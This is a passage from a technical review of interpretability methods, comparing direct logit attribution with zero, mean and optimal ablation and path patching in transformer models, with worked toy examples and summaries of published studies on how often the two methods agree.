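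Spoofing can also affect how a whole circuit is judged. Li and Janson took the circuit Wang and colleagues had found by hand for this task and ablated every connection outside it. With the older kinds of ablation, an automated search could find circuits with fewer connections and a loss 84–85% lower, which makes the hand-made circuit look poor. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower.

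Optimal ablation requires a separate optimisation for each component and task. It may also leave some spoofing, because a component that always sends strong, exact information may have no neutral value. Li and Janson note that the chosen vectors may also activate mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for the task. A small effect then shows only that the model could do nearly as well with a constant in the component's place, not that the component does little in a normal run.

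### When an unnatural activation does harm

A replacement can be realistic on its own and still create an unrealistic state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Take the horizontal coordinate from the natural activation (r, 0) and the vertical coordinate from another, (0, r). The combination, (r, r), lies about 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc. Grant and colleagues call such states divergent, and found them with all three intervention methods they tested on real models, all of which are more elaborate than ablating a head.

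Divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect the rest of the computation. When the next step multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, a change v makes no difference if Wv = 0, because then W(h + v) = Wh. Other changes make an activation unnatural but are too small to affect later layers, for example when those layers use only the sign of a number and the change doesn't flip it.

The harmful kind, which Grant and colleagues call "pernicious", activates a pathway that is inactive on all natural inputs. They built a small network in which three hidden units can push the decision towards class A. Natural inputs from class A activate only the first or the second unit. To make the network classify class B inputs as A, they used a common technique, adding the average difference between the two classes. The decision flipped, but for one of the two class B inputs it flipped only because the third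 unit switched on. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the intervention had used the model's normal pathway to A.

The same intervention can also change the network's behaviour in ways that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class, C, and an extra input from the context. When that input was below 0.75, the patched network answered A as before. Between 0.75 and 1 it answered C, which the unpatched network would never do at those values. Ruling out such effects would require testing every possible context.

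Whether a divergence matters therefore depends on the claim. The third unit is compatible with the claim that adding the vector makes the network answer A, but it undermines the claim that the network normally reaches A this way. Grant and colleagues suggest training interventions to stay close to natural activations. This reduced divergence in a 7-billion-parameter model without making the interventions less accurate, but they note that even a small divergence can activate a hidden pathway.

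Li and Janson doubt that ablations of internal components should be judged by whether they keep values natural. The components' outputs are so closely related that changing almost any one of them produces a combination the model has never seen. They also point out that a natural value can mislead, as in the example with two inputs, where the component regularly produces the false value.

### When zero and mean ablation disagree

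In Gemma-2-2B, zero ablation and mean ablation led to incompatible conclusions about which attention heads drive a feature (a learned direction in the residual stream) that fires when a word occurs for the second time. The test prompts all had the form "A B … A". Zeroing head 3 in layer 12 cut the feature's activity by 57%, compared with 12% for head 6 and 19% for head 0, so head 3 looked like the driver. But replacing head 3's output with its average over the same prompts (mean ablation) *raised* the activity by 7%. The largest change under mean ablation was a 14% increase, from head 2, which had almost no effect when zeroed, so no head looked like a driver under this method.

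The two results differ because only zero ablation removes head 3's average output. The difference may be due to spoofing, with the feature reacting to an output of zero that the head never produced in training. But mean ablation may also have missed a real contribution. Every test prompt contained a repeated word, so if head 3 signals "this word has occurred before", that signal is part of its average, and mean ablation leaves it in place. Averaging over prompts without repetition would help to separate these explanations. The result comes from one feature in one layer, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

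Zero and mean ablation tend to agree more closely when a model's average activations are near zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods across a large set of grammar tests, ablating individual entries of the residual stream rather than heads. In five models, including Llama and Mistral, the accuracy drops from the two methods had correlations between 0.988 and 0.999. These models' average activations were around 0.0001 or less, so both methods inserted nearly the same value. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and only 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages were often well away from zero. Much ablation research uses GPT-2, so the results of that research may be unusually sensitive to the choice between zero and mean ablation.

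Zero and mean ablation can also give consistent results for attention heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identified five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Zero ablation of these heads lowered the score by 40.6 and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3, a difference well within the variation between samples. Ablating five random heads lowered it by only about 6. A claim is easier to trust when both methods support it, because removing the constant part of the output can't explain the result.

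### Effects that the metric hides

Even with a well-chosen replacement, an ablation can seem to do nothing if the measure of performance can't register the change. Accuracy had this problem on Huang's addition and copying tasks. On the copying task, the average log probability of the right word was −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%. Removing one of the five most important heads typically reduced this to roughly 29%, a drop that accuracy would miss whenever the right word was still the most likely.

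Log probability can also saturate. With two possible answers and a logit difference of 10, the log probability of the right one is already almost 0, so an ablation that halves the logit difference to 5 lowers the log probability by less than 0.01. This is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree.

The choice of metric can change which part of the prompt seems important. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL while the model recalled facts, and calculated the ratio of the effects at the subject's last token to those at other tokens. When they corrupted the prompt by swapping the subject, the ratio was 4.33 measured by probability but 1.22 measured by logit difference. When they used random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the subject's last token seemed more important than the other tokens by probability but less important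 by logit difference.

### Compared with what?

Some components will always rank in the top five, even if every measured effect is noise. To test whether the top heads stand out, Huang generated 200 copying prompts of the form "w1 w2 w3 w4. w1 w2 w3", where the correct continuation is w4. Huang used half of the prompts to select the five heads with the largest effects and the other half to measure those heads again. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same in both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

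Huang then compared the selected heads with 1,000 random sets of five heads, and with another 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the selected ones. The second comparison matters because four of the five selected heads were in the first two layers, where any damage can spread through the rest of the model. The average effect was 0.41 for the selected heads, 0.05 for the sets from the same layers and 0.03 for the random sets, and none of the 2,000 control sets matched the selected heads.

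It is less clear that the heads matter to copying in particular, since they also affect addition. To test this, Huang subtracted each set's effect on addition from its effect on copying. The selected heads had a gap of 0.139 in favour of copying, and about 8% of the random sets had a gap at least as large. In a rerun with 500 examples per task, planned in advance and reported whatever the outcome, the gap fell to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets had a gap at least as large. In DistilGPT2 the gap was 0.492 and no random set reached it, so the test supported a copying-specific effect in the smaller model but not in GPT-2 small.

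Huang concludes that the GPT-2 heads have a causal effect on copying, but does not claim that the effect is specific or that the heads carry out the copying. The experiments used only zero ablation, one split of the examples and two closely related models, so some of the measured effect may be spoofing.

Larger models show a similar lack of specificity. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each example, they used a fast estimate of activation patching to pick the top 10% of heads and MLP layers. They defined a task's circuit as the components picked in at least half of the examples. On most tasks, zeroing the circuit did more damage than zeroing a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLP layers, but zeroing another task's circuit did almost as much damage. The difference between zeroing a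 task's own circuit and another task's averaged 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one way of estimating importance and 5.4 with another. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions.

Random controls can't reveal this problem, because ablating a component that every task needs will also do more damage than ablating a random one. The circuits Li and Subramani found for different tasks overlapped heavily, mostly because they shared MLP layers. When they repeated the analysis with individual neurons, performance on a task fell far more when they ablated its own circuit than when they ablated another task's. However, these circuits included only the neurons that recurred across a task's examples, about 4% of those selected for a typical example, so they left out most of what the method had found important for any single prompt.

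## When should the two methods agree?

A component's attribution and its ablation effect could be equal if nothing else in the model reacted to the ablation. In practice, the ablation changes the residual stream that later components read and the number that the final normalisation divides by. The gap between the two scores depends mainly on these reactions. Definitions from the study of causation separate these reactions from the component's own contribution.

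### Direct, indirect and total effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) uses the example of a contraceptive pill that may cause blood clots. Pregnancy can also cause clots, so the pill indirectly lowers the risk by preventing pregnancies. An ordinary trial measures only the total effect, which combines the direct harm with the indirect benefit. A pill that directly causes clots could therefore leave the overall number of clots unchanged.

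In a language model, the component plays the part of the pill, the later components play the part of the pregnancies, and the logit difference is the outcome. Let M(a, Z) be the logit difference when the component adds the vector a to the final sum and the later components output Z. Their outputs depend on what the component wrote, so let Z(a) be their outputs when it wrote a. If an ablation replaces a with a′, then

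total effect = M(a, Z(a)) − M(a′, Z(a′)),

direct effect = M(a, Z(a)) − M(a′, Z(a)),

indirect effect = M(a, Z(a)) − M(a, Z(a′)).

"Total effect" is another name for the ablation effect. All three effects are written as drops, so a positive number means the component helped. Pearl and McGrath et al. subtract in the opposite order, so their signs are reversed.

For a long time, the indirect effect was the hardest to define. Holding the later variables fixed isolates the direct effect, but it can't block the direct route while leaving the others open. Pearl solved this by keeping the cause unchanged and giving the later variables the values they would have had if the cause had changed. Researchers can rarely do this with people, because nobody can be both treated and untreated, but it is easy with a neural network, because they can save every value from one run and insert it into another.

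*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes how to measure a head's direct, indirect and total effects. Swapping the head's output at the end of the model, after all later components have run, measures the direct effect. Swapping it during the run and restoring the original at the end measures the indirect effect. Swapping it during the run and leaving it swapped measures the total effect. The direct and indirect effects are easy to mix up. The paper's main text describes the direct effect in words that match the appendix's procedure for the indirect effect.

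What a head appears to do can depend on whether you measure its direct, indirect or total effect. Gould and colleagues studied a head in Pythia-1.4B that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". They mean-ablated it on ordinary text and looked at the prompts where this made the model's predictions worse. Prompts where the head was counting up accounted for about 38% of its benefit measured by the direct effect, 27% by the total effect and 6.5% by the indirect effect. So counting makes up much of the head's direct contribution, while later components seem to use its output mostly for other things.

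Pearl shows that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models but not in general. Suppose a drug and aspirin work only in combination, and a patient takes aspirin only when given the drug. The direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without aspirin, and the indirect effect is zero because aspirin does nothing without the drug. But the patient still recovers when treated, so the total effect is not zero.

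The last step before a transformer's final normalisation is a sum. If the normalisation scale is fixed, M(a, Z) is therefore one term that depends on a plus another that depends on Z, and the direct and indirect effects add up exactly to the total effect, however nonlinear the later layers are. Only the final normalisation can break this additivity. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) calculates the indirect effect by subtracting the direct effect from the total. Its indirect effect therefore includes any interaction through the normalisation, and can differ slightly from the one Gould and colleagues' method would give.

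### Attribution as a direct effect

With the scale σ fixed, the link between attribution and the direct effect takes one line. Let r be the final residual stream vector and u the direction that separates "Mary" from "John". Replacing a with a′, and nothing else, changes r to r − a + a′, so

direct effect = (r · u)/σ − ((r − a + a′) · u)/σ = (a · u)/σ − (a′ · u)/σ = DLA(a) − DLA(a′).

The other components' outputs cancel out, so the direct effect of an ablation is the attribution of the component's old output minus the attribution of its new output, a′. Zero ablation sets a′ to zero, which removes the second term. Direct logit attribution therefore equals the direct effect of zero ablation, provided that the scale stays fixed.

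For any other ablation, the second term matters. Suppose a head's attribution is 3 on the current prompt and the attribution of its average output is 2.5. Zero ablation directly removes 3, but mean ablation directly removes only 0.5. Someone who compared the head's attribution of 3 with a mean-ablation effect of 0.5 might conclude that later components had made up for most of the loss, even if none of them had reacted. The researcher has to subtract 2.5 from the attribution before comparing it with the mean-ablation effect.

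McGrath and colleagues replaced outputs with those from other prompts. They consider the second term typically negligible if the other prompts are well chosen, because a replacement that still strongly promoted the original answer would be a poor ablation. This is plausible for their prompts, which ask for different facts, but the term would not be negligible for a component that writes nearly the same helpful vector on every prompt.

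A similar mismatch can appear when researchers average over many prompts. Suppose they always measure "has" against "have", and they replace a head's output with its average over the same prompts they test. If the scale is also the same on every prompt, the direct effect of this mean ablation averages exactly zero, even though the average attribution can be large. The effect is zero because the head's deviations from its average output cancel across the prompts.

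The Mary and John task largely avoids this problem, because the correct name changes from prompt to prompt. If each name in a pair is the correct answer equally often, a constant preference for one name helps on half the prompts and hurts on the other half. The attribution of the average output then averages to zero across the prompts, so the average attribution equals the average direct effect of mean ablation.

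### What the rest of the model adds back or loses

In a full ablation, the later components and the scale change too. Let b be a later component's output at the last token in the normal run, and b′ its output in the ablated run. If every DLA score uses the original scale σ, then

ablation effect = DLA(a) − DLA(a′) + the sum of [DLA(b) − DLA(b′)] over all later components − N.

The last term, N, is what the normalisation adds back. If σ′ is the scale after the ablation and M′ is the new logit difference without the final bias, then N = (1 − σ′/σ) × M′. So the ablation effect is the direct contribution removed, minus whatever later components and the normalisation add back, plus whatever they lose.

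Suppose a head's attribution is 1.2 and a researcher sets its output to zero. One later head adds 0.5 more to Mary's lead than before, a later MLP layer adds 0.3 less, and the normalisation adds back 0.1. The ablation effect is 1.2 − 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.9.

The sum only needs to include what later components write at the last token. A component can influence the answer through a long chain of heads at other positions, but the logits change only if the last component in the chain writes a different vector at the last token. As McGrath and colleagues put it, "every change in logits eventually occurs due to a direct effect". They call the summed change in the later layers' direct effects the compensatory effect.

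They had expected ablation to give the larger score, reasoning that removing a layer destroys its own contribution and may also break the layers that rely on it. In terms of the equation, this assumes that later components lose more than they add back. Erasure and self-repair can each make the ablation effect much smaller than the attribution.

### The conditions for agreement

The two scores are equal only if the later components' changes sum to zero in the direction u. This happens if no later component reads the ablated output, or if their responses cancel. At least some later components are likely to respond, because a normalisation step also comes before each attention and MLP layer. Baroni and colleagues point out that every component affects nearly all later ones through the scale of those steps, even if they don't read the direction in which it writes. In most cases, researchers can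 at best hope that the responses are small.

For the two methods to agree, the final normalisation must also leave the remaining logit difference unchanged when a component is ablated. This is true in a model without LayerNorm, and nearly true if the normalisation scale barely changes or the remaining logit difference is close to zero.

The researcher controls the other conditions. The value that replaces the component's output has to match the attribution's baseline, as it does with zero ablation, or with mean ablation if the component's average contribution is subtracted from its attribution. Both methods also have to use the same metric, because an attribution measured as a logit difference need not equal a drop in probability or accuracy.

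Differences in token position are easier to overlook. Attribution measures only what a component writes at the last token, but researchers often ablate a head at every token, which also removes what it wrote at earlier positions. Ablating the head only at the last token avoids this mismatch.

The two methods can rank components in the same order even when their scores differ. Suppose that whenever a component is ablated, later components restore 70% of its lost contribution. Each ablation effect would then be 30% of the component's direct attribution, but the rankings would match. The rankings can differ when later components restore a larger share for some components than for others.

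These conditions explain why the two methods should agree more in later layers. In GPT-2 small, only the final normalisation comes after the last MLP layer, so that layer's ablation effect is exactly its direct effect. A head in the last attention layer has only that MLP layer between it and the final normalisation. In models such as Pythia, where the attention and MLP layers of each block take the same input, a head in the last block has no later component. However, the last layers can also strongly affect the scale used in the final normalisation, so the two scores may still differ.

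The two methods can disagree even about a component near the end of the model if an MLP layer follows it. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), which studies sign errors in models' mathematics, found late heads in Gemma with an attribution of zero. On one type of problem, ablating these heads still changed the lead of the sign that the model wrote. The heads acted only through later MLP layers, which is partly why the study tested every head by ablation.

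Early components have far more of the model after them than late ones do. A head in GPT-2 small's first layer can affect 132 later heads and all 12 MLP layers. The first MLP layer is an extreme case. When Wang and colleagues ablated the MLP layers one at a time on the Mary and John task, the model still did well except when they removed the first one.

Gould and colleagues' work shows why such an early layer may have little direct effect on the right answer. The first MLP layer writes a representation of the day, which a later head uses to turn "Monday" into "Tuesday". When they decoded the residual stream just after the first MLP layer, using a trained translation step, the next item in the sequence was the top prediction less than 1% of the time. The decoded predictions instead completed common word pairs, such as "morning" after "Sunday".

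### Measuring the direct effect with path patching

Direct logit attribution calculates the direct effect from a formula, but researchers can also measure it with an intervention. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching for this purpose. To find which heads in GPT-2 small directly affect the choice between "Mary" and "John", they took these steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, and save all the outputs.
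2. Run the original prompt again, but insert the head's output from the altered version.
3. Hold every other head at its saved output from the original prompt, and let the MLP layers and normalisation steps recompute.
4. Measure how far the logit difference falls.

In the altered prompt no name occurs twice, so the inserted output has no information about who should get the drink. Inserting it at three heads in layers 9 and 10 caused a large drop in the logit difference, while inserting it at two heads in layers 10 and 11 caused a large rise. Wang and colleagues also used this method to change only the input that determines where the first three heads attend. They found four earlier heads, in layers 7 and 8, that make those three attend less to "John".

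Their version blocks routes through other heads but leaves routes through MLP layers open, so it does not quite measure the direct effect as defined above. If a later MLP layer erases part of what a head wrote, this method counts the erasure as part of the head's direct effect. To measure the strict direct effect, researchers have to freeze the MLP layers as well.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of routes. They illustrate it with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream:

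output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input x appears four times, once for each route to the output. Ablating f₀ changes both occurrences of f₀. Path patching can change just the second, which adds to the output directly, and leave the one inside f₁ unchanged. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that the result is a deterministic version of what Pearl calls a path-specific effect, the part of a cause's influence that travels along chosen routes.

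They used the method on a two-layer model without MLP layers to study induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it. They first guessed that these heads copy the token straight from its embedding. This hypothesis scored 64.1% on a scale where 0% is no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant and 100% reproduces the model's loss exactly. Adding the paths through which first-layer heads read the same token raised the score to 86.2%. Even in this small model, first-layer heads affected the output through later heads, and direct logit attribution would not credit the first-layer heads with that effect.

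Path patching also provides a check on attribution. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) studies how GPT-2 picks an end year later than the start year. It multiplied the outputs of neurons in a late MLP layer by the unembedding, without the final normalisation. Then, only on the direct route to the logits, it replaced each neuron's output with its output on a prompt where the start year ended in 01. The two methods showed essentially the same pattern of favoured and disfavoured years, differing only in magnitude. Some difference is expected because the projection left out the normalisation scale and did not subtract the replacement output.

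Patching ten of these neurons together also gave the same result as adding up their separate direct effects, as the derivation predicts when the scale hardly changes. Total effects need not add up this way, because later components can react differently when the neurons are removed together than when each is removed alone.

### A model with six components

A toy model makes it possible to follow all of these effects at once. Suppose the scale is always 1, every ablation uses zeros, and six components determine Mary's lead over John:

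- A writes +2, and B reads A's output and erases 70% of it by writing −1.4.
- C writes nothing in the direction of either name, but D needs C's output to write +1.5.
- F writes +2. E is a backup that writes nothing while F is working and +1.6 if F is gone.

| Component | Attribution (direct effect) | Indirect effect | Ablation effect (total effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| B | −1.4 | 0 | −1.4 |
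| C | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| D | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 2.0 | −1.6 | 0.4 |
| Sum | 4.1 | −1.5 | 2.6 |

The attributions add up to the logit difference of 4.1, as they must. The ablation effects add up to 2.6, but this total has no particular meaning because each effect comes from a separate run. A researcher who kept the top two components would choose A and F by attribution but C and D by ablation.

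A writes +2, but removing it lowers Mary's lead by only 0.6 because B then has nothing to erase. If B erased 120% instead of 70%, removing A would increase Mary's lead by 0.4. Lieberum and colleagues note that in real models, indirect effects could cancel a component's direct effect or even reverse the sign of the total. Path patching would measure A's effect as the full 2 if B were an attention head. If B were an MLP layer, Wang and colleagues' version would measure 0.6, because it lets MLP layers respond.

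Both methods give B a score of −1.4, since no later component reads its output. B works against "Mary" only by reducing what A wrote, so once A is gone, removing B changes nothing. The matching scores measure the size of B's contribution but don't show that it depends on A.

C and D together produce a single contribution of 1.5. Attribution assigns all of it to D, which writes it, while ablation assigns 1.5 to each component because removing either one eliminates the contribution. Lieberum and colleagues found a head like C in layer 24 of Chinchilla. This head moves information about the correct answer to the last token, where later heads use that information to choose the right letter. Its total effect is large, but most of it comes through those later heads.

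F shows the opposite pattern. It writes +2, but removing it lowers the total by only 0.4 because E then supplies 1.6. E scores zero on both methods, so they agree, but both miss that E compensates when F is removed. Removing E and F together lowers the total by 2.0, although their separate ablation effects add up to only 0.4.

Removing A and B together causes a drop of 0.6, and removing C and D together causes a drop of 1.5. For all three pairs, the joint ablation effect equals the sum of the pair's attributions, and the three joint effects add up to 4.1. The methods agree because each pair includes every component that responds to its members.

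In a real model, a group that includes every component that responds might be most of the network, so adding up attributions for a smaller group can't replace ablating it. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) sums the attributions of selected heads but does not assume that the total matches the effect of intervening on them, because the final normalisation and later interactions can be nonlinear. It tests the heads by changing them all in the same run.

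## How closely do the two methods agree in real models?

Published comparisons of the two methods range from close agreement to a negative correlation, but many used different baselines, token positions or examples for one than for the other. Any of these mismatches can lower the correlation even if the ablation doesn't change any later component's output.

Measured agreement also depends on the statistic used. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) tested a different pair of methods on Llama-3.1-70B: full activation patching of each head, and attribution patching, which estimates the same effects from gradients. The Pearson correlation, which compares the sizes of the effects, was 0.983. The Spearman correlation, which compares only their ranks, was 0.60, even though 19 of the top 20 heads were the same. This is probably because most of the model's thousands of heads have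 effects close to zero, so their order is mostly noise, and a rank correlation gives this noise as much weight as the order of the top heads.

### Agreement about what a head does

The two methods agree most closely on what a single head does, rather than on how much it matters. Gould and colleagues looked for three behaviours besides counting up in their "successor head", which turns "Monday" into "Tuesday": completing an acronym, promoting a later item in a sequence (such as "third" after "first") and copying an earlier word. The table shows how much of the head's benefit came from each behaviour.

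| Effect and replacement | Counting up | Acronyms | Later item | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, resampled | 33% | 11% | 10% | 11% |
| Total, resampled | 30% | 6.5% | 11% | 6.2% |
| Total, mean | 27% | 8.2% | 10% | 8.4% |
| Indirect, resampled | 5.8% | 2.7% | 11% | 8% |
| Indirect, mean | 6.5% | 2.8% | 12% | 9.0% |

Counting up is the head's main behaviour by both direct and total effect, and the choice of replacement makes little difference. Only the indirect effect looks different, with about 70% of its benefit falling outside all four behaviours.

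This comparison is fair because the direct and total effects use the same prompts, replacements and measure of performance. But the shares can match even if the effects differ in size, because later components might restore the same fraction of the lost benefit for every behaviour.

The difference affects one of Gould and colleagues' conclusions. They describe successor heads as necessary for continuing numbered lists because, on all 64 lists they tested, ablating the successor head lowered the right answer's logit more than ablating any other head did. However, they measured only the direct effect. The result shows that the head writes the next number, but later components might still have supplied it in a full ablation.

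Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) compared the two methods across many heads in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* and found "a strong degree of alignment". They were studying whether language models make the same mistakes as people on everyday questions, such as whether a painting to the north of someone is still to the north after that person turns around. They ablated individual heads to check that attribution was a reasonable guide to each head's importance.

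Their task suits attribution well because each question has two possible endings, which give a natural logit difference. A few heads with very large effects can dominate the Pearson correlations they used, so the result supports using attribution to find the most influential heads but is weaker evidence about the order of the rest.

### Partial agreement in Chinchilla

In Chinchilla, attribution was only a rough guide to a component's total effect, which Lieberum and colleagues wrote "seems to track the direct only somewhat". They separately patched each of the 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) that supplied 80% of the positive contribution to the right letter. For each component, they ran the model on one multiple-choice question, inserted the component's output from another question with a different right letter, and measured how far that other letter's logit rose relative to the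 average of the four letters.

The two components with the highest attributions had much smaller total effects. The difference in baselines can't explain this, because it should have made the total effects larger. Suppose a head adds 3 to the right letter, relative to the average of the four letters. These relative contributions sum to zero, so the head adds −1 on average to each wrong letter. Inserting its output from the second question changes its contribution to the new letter from −1 to 3. The patch should therefore raise that letter by about 4 if the outputs of later components don't change, compared with an attribution of 3.

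Lieberum and colleagues suggest that later layers may weaken logits that are too strong, which would make the model less overconfident. They also mention that the effect could be an artefact of mixing activations from two prompts, or of holding the normalisation scale fixed when calculating the attributions. They didn't test any of these explanations.

Head 18 in layer 24 differed in the opposite way, with a total effect far above its attribution. It passes information about the right answer to later heads, which Lieberum and colleagues call "correct letter" heads. These heads use the information to find the letter in front of the right answer and copy it to the output. The letter's identity seems to come from many MLP layers in the early and middle parts of the network, which write at the positions of the four letters.

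Attribution at the last token misses those MLP outputs. The patching experiment tested only the 45 components with the highest attributions, so it couldn't reveal those outputs either, and it provides little evidence of how many important components attribution missed.

Patching all 45 components at once recovered most of the model's accuracy and loss. Lieberum and colleagues repeated the test with each of the four letters as the right answer, using 128 prompts per letter. Patching the whole group also overrides any changes the components would make in response to one another, which may be why the joint result looks cleaner than the individual ones. However, the inserted outputs came from a run in which earlier layers had already computed the answer. The test supports the claim that the answer reaches the output through these components, but it doesn't show that each one contributes in proportion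 to its attribution.

### Equal attributions, unequal effects

Heads with equally large attributions can have very different ablation effects. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* tested models on questions whose answer depends on one sentence hidden in a long text. It scored each head by how much of the head's contribution to the answer's logit came from the hidden sentence rather than the rest of the text. Mean-ablating the highest-scoring heads made the models' answers much worse. The lowest-scoring heads contributed just as much to the answer's logit but drew mostly on other parts of the text. Ablating them did no more harm than ablating random heads.

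Two mismatches may exaggerate this difference. If the lowest-scoring heads write similar vectors on every prompt, mean ablation leaves most of their contribution in place. The ablation results also use ROUGE-L, which measures how much the generated answer overlaps with a reference answer, so an ablation can lower the right word's logit without changing the text or the score. Even so, the result is evidence against a common worry about circularity, that ablating heads chosen for their attribution will always harm the answer, whatever those heads do.

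*Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) also suggests that the projection onto the output is not enough to identify the heads that matter most. In a classification task, the model correctly identified 161 fewer positive cases after ablation of six heads chosen by their projection alone, and 257 fewer when the six were chosen by a score that combined the projection with a separate measure of their contribution. Both effects were small. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, fell by 0.009 and 0.014 respectively.

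In models that take both images and text, ablating a single head may have almost no effect to compare with attribution. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) ablated heads one at a time and found no significant change in the logit for most examples. It concluded that many heads together pass information from the image to the text. Its method therefore ablates 75% of the heads at once to estimate what each contributes.

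Attribution needs an extra step in some of these models. In Llama-3.2, image information enters through cross-attention heads, and a learned gate scales their outputs before they reach the residual stream. Attribution should use the scaled outputs, because the model never adds the unscaled ones to the stream. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) applies this scaling before comparing these heads with ordinary ones, and 13 of the 20 heads with the highest attributions were then cross-attention heads.

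### Errors in both directions

One of the best-matched comparisons found large errors in both directions. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* studied cases where a model writes one wrong sign in an otherwise correct solution, such as a minus where a determinant needs a plus. It replayed the model's own text up to that point and measured the written sign's lead over the other sign. Both methods used this lead as their metric, and the ablations changed a head's output only at the position where the model chooses the sign. Most ablations set that output to zero, which is also the baseline for attribution.

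| Head | Task | Attribution | Ablation effect | Same examples? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, layer 36, head 33 | Determinants | 2.89 | 0.46 (rerun: −0.01) | Yes |
| Phi-4, layer 36, head 33 | Integration | 3.99 | 0.23 (rerun: 0.04) | Yes |
| Mistral-Small, layer 38, head 7 | Integration | 0.87 | 0.05 | No |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, layer 77, head 44 | Determinants | 0.36 | 0.17 (mean ablation) | No |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 60, head 5 | Integration | about 0 | 1.01 | Yes |
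| Gemma-3-27B, layer 60, head 4 | Integration | −0.01 | −1.36 | Yes |

Someone relying on attribution would have picked the head in Phi-4 first, since it scored higher than any MLP layer, but ablating it did very little. In Gemma, attribution would have missed two heads with sizeable effects, one supporting the written sign and one opposing it. On new examples, these effects shrank to 0.45 and −0.51 but kept the same direction.

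One weakness of the Phi-4 result is that the effect dropped from 0.46 to −0.01 in a rerun. Replaying a fixed text should give the same answer each time, so something in the set-up seems to have changed. Huang's misplaced hook shows how easily an ablation can go wrong without an error message. But the effect was far below the attribution in both runs, so the two methods disagree whichever run was right.

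The final normalisation may account for part of the gap. On determinants, the wrong sign's median lead in Phi-4 was 17.8, so subtracting 2.89 leaves about 14.9. If removing the head also shrinks the normalisation scale by 5%, the remaining lead grows by about 0.8. Using a logit difference does little to prevent this when the difference is so large.

The same study also tested groups of five MLP layers picked using attribution and the logit lens. It removed only the part of each layer's output that lay along a direction associated with the sign. On new determinant problems, this lowered the lead by 4.25 in Llama-3.3-70B, compared with an average of 0.67 for random sets of five layers. In Qwen the figures were 2.52 and 0.42. In Phi-4, however, the selection did worse than chance. Removing this part from the chosen layers lowered the lead by only 0.19, compared with 2.70 for random sets.

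### Disagreement in reward models

The sharpest disagreement comes from Nadaf's study of two 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Nadaf scored all 64 attention and MLP layers in each model by both attribution and patching. To patch a layer, Nadaf ran the model on the better of two answers, replaced the layer's output with its output on the worse answer, and measured the change in reward. The table gives the rank correlations between the absolute values of the two scores.

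| Model | Helpfulness | Safety | Correctness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.067 | −0.255 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | 0.075 | 0.125 | −0.027 |

On Skywork's helpfulness example, the last three MLP layers had the highest attributions (up to 5.60, for the final one), but patching them had almost no effect. The largest patching effects came from the first two MLP layers (30.31 and 11.53) and the first attention layer (6.09).

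Each correlation comes from a single pair of answers, so the comparison uses only three pairs per model. The attribution rankings were stable across many more examples, with the final MLP layer in the top ten for at least 192 of 200 pairs in every category. The patching rankings may be much less stable. Nadaf acknowledges that the correlations are estimates for particular examples, but considers the conclusion robust because it holds across six combinations of model and category.

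All six combinations share a more serious problem. Nadaf measured attribution only at the last token but patched each layer at every position the two answers had in common. When the answers use different words, this replaces the layer's output for one word with its output for another throughout the answer. Patching the first MLP layer then changes much of the input to later layers. The rewards for the two answers in a helpfulness pair differed by only 6.4 on average, so an effect of 30.31 suggests that the patch did more than turn a good answer into a worse one. It may have produced a garbled input that resembled neither answer.

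The mismatch can also hide the effects of late layers. If the better answer is longer, the patch stops before its last token, and the model computes the reward from that token. The final MLP layer can affect the reward only through its output there, so patching it would have no effect, whatever the layer computes. If the better answer is shorter, the patch gives its last token the output from a token partway through the worse answer, which is not the output that attribution uses for comparison.

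Nadaf attributes the result to redundancy, with parallel routes making up for the loss of a late MLP layer. This can't explain the result for the final MLP layer, because only the normalisation comes after it. Redundancy may still matter for earlier layers, but the experiment didn't test it, and the mismatch in positions could produce much of the pattern.

Other evidence suggests that attribution can be a poor guide to the effects of whole layers. For example, McGrath and colleagues found a marked gap between the two methods in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. But Nadaf's negative correlations are weak evidence that they rank components in opposite orders.

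### What predicts agreement

Agreement is more likely when the two methods share a baseline. The successor head's results barely changed between mean and resample ablation, because Gould and colleagues used each replacement to measure both the direct and the total effect. Patching from a contrasting prompt is a stronger intervention than deletion, because it supplies evidence for a different answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* notes that patching can change a response even when other components would preserve it after an ablation.

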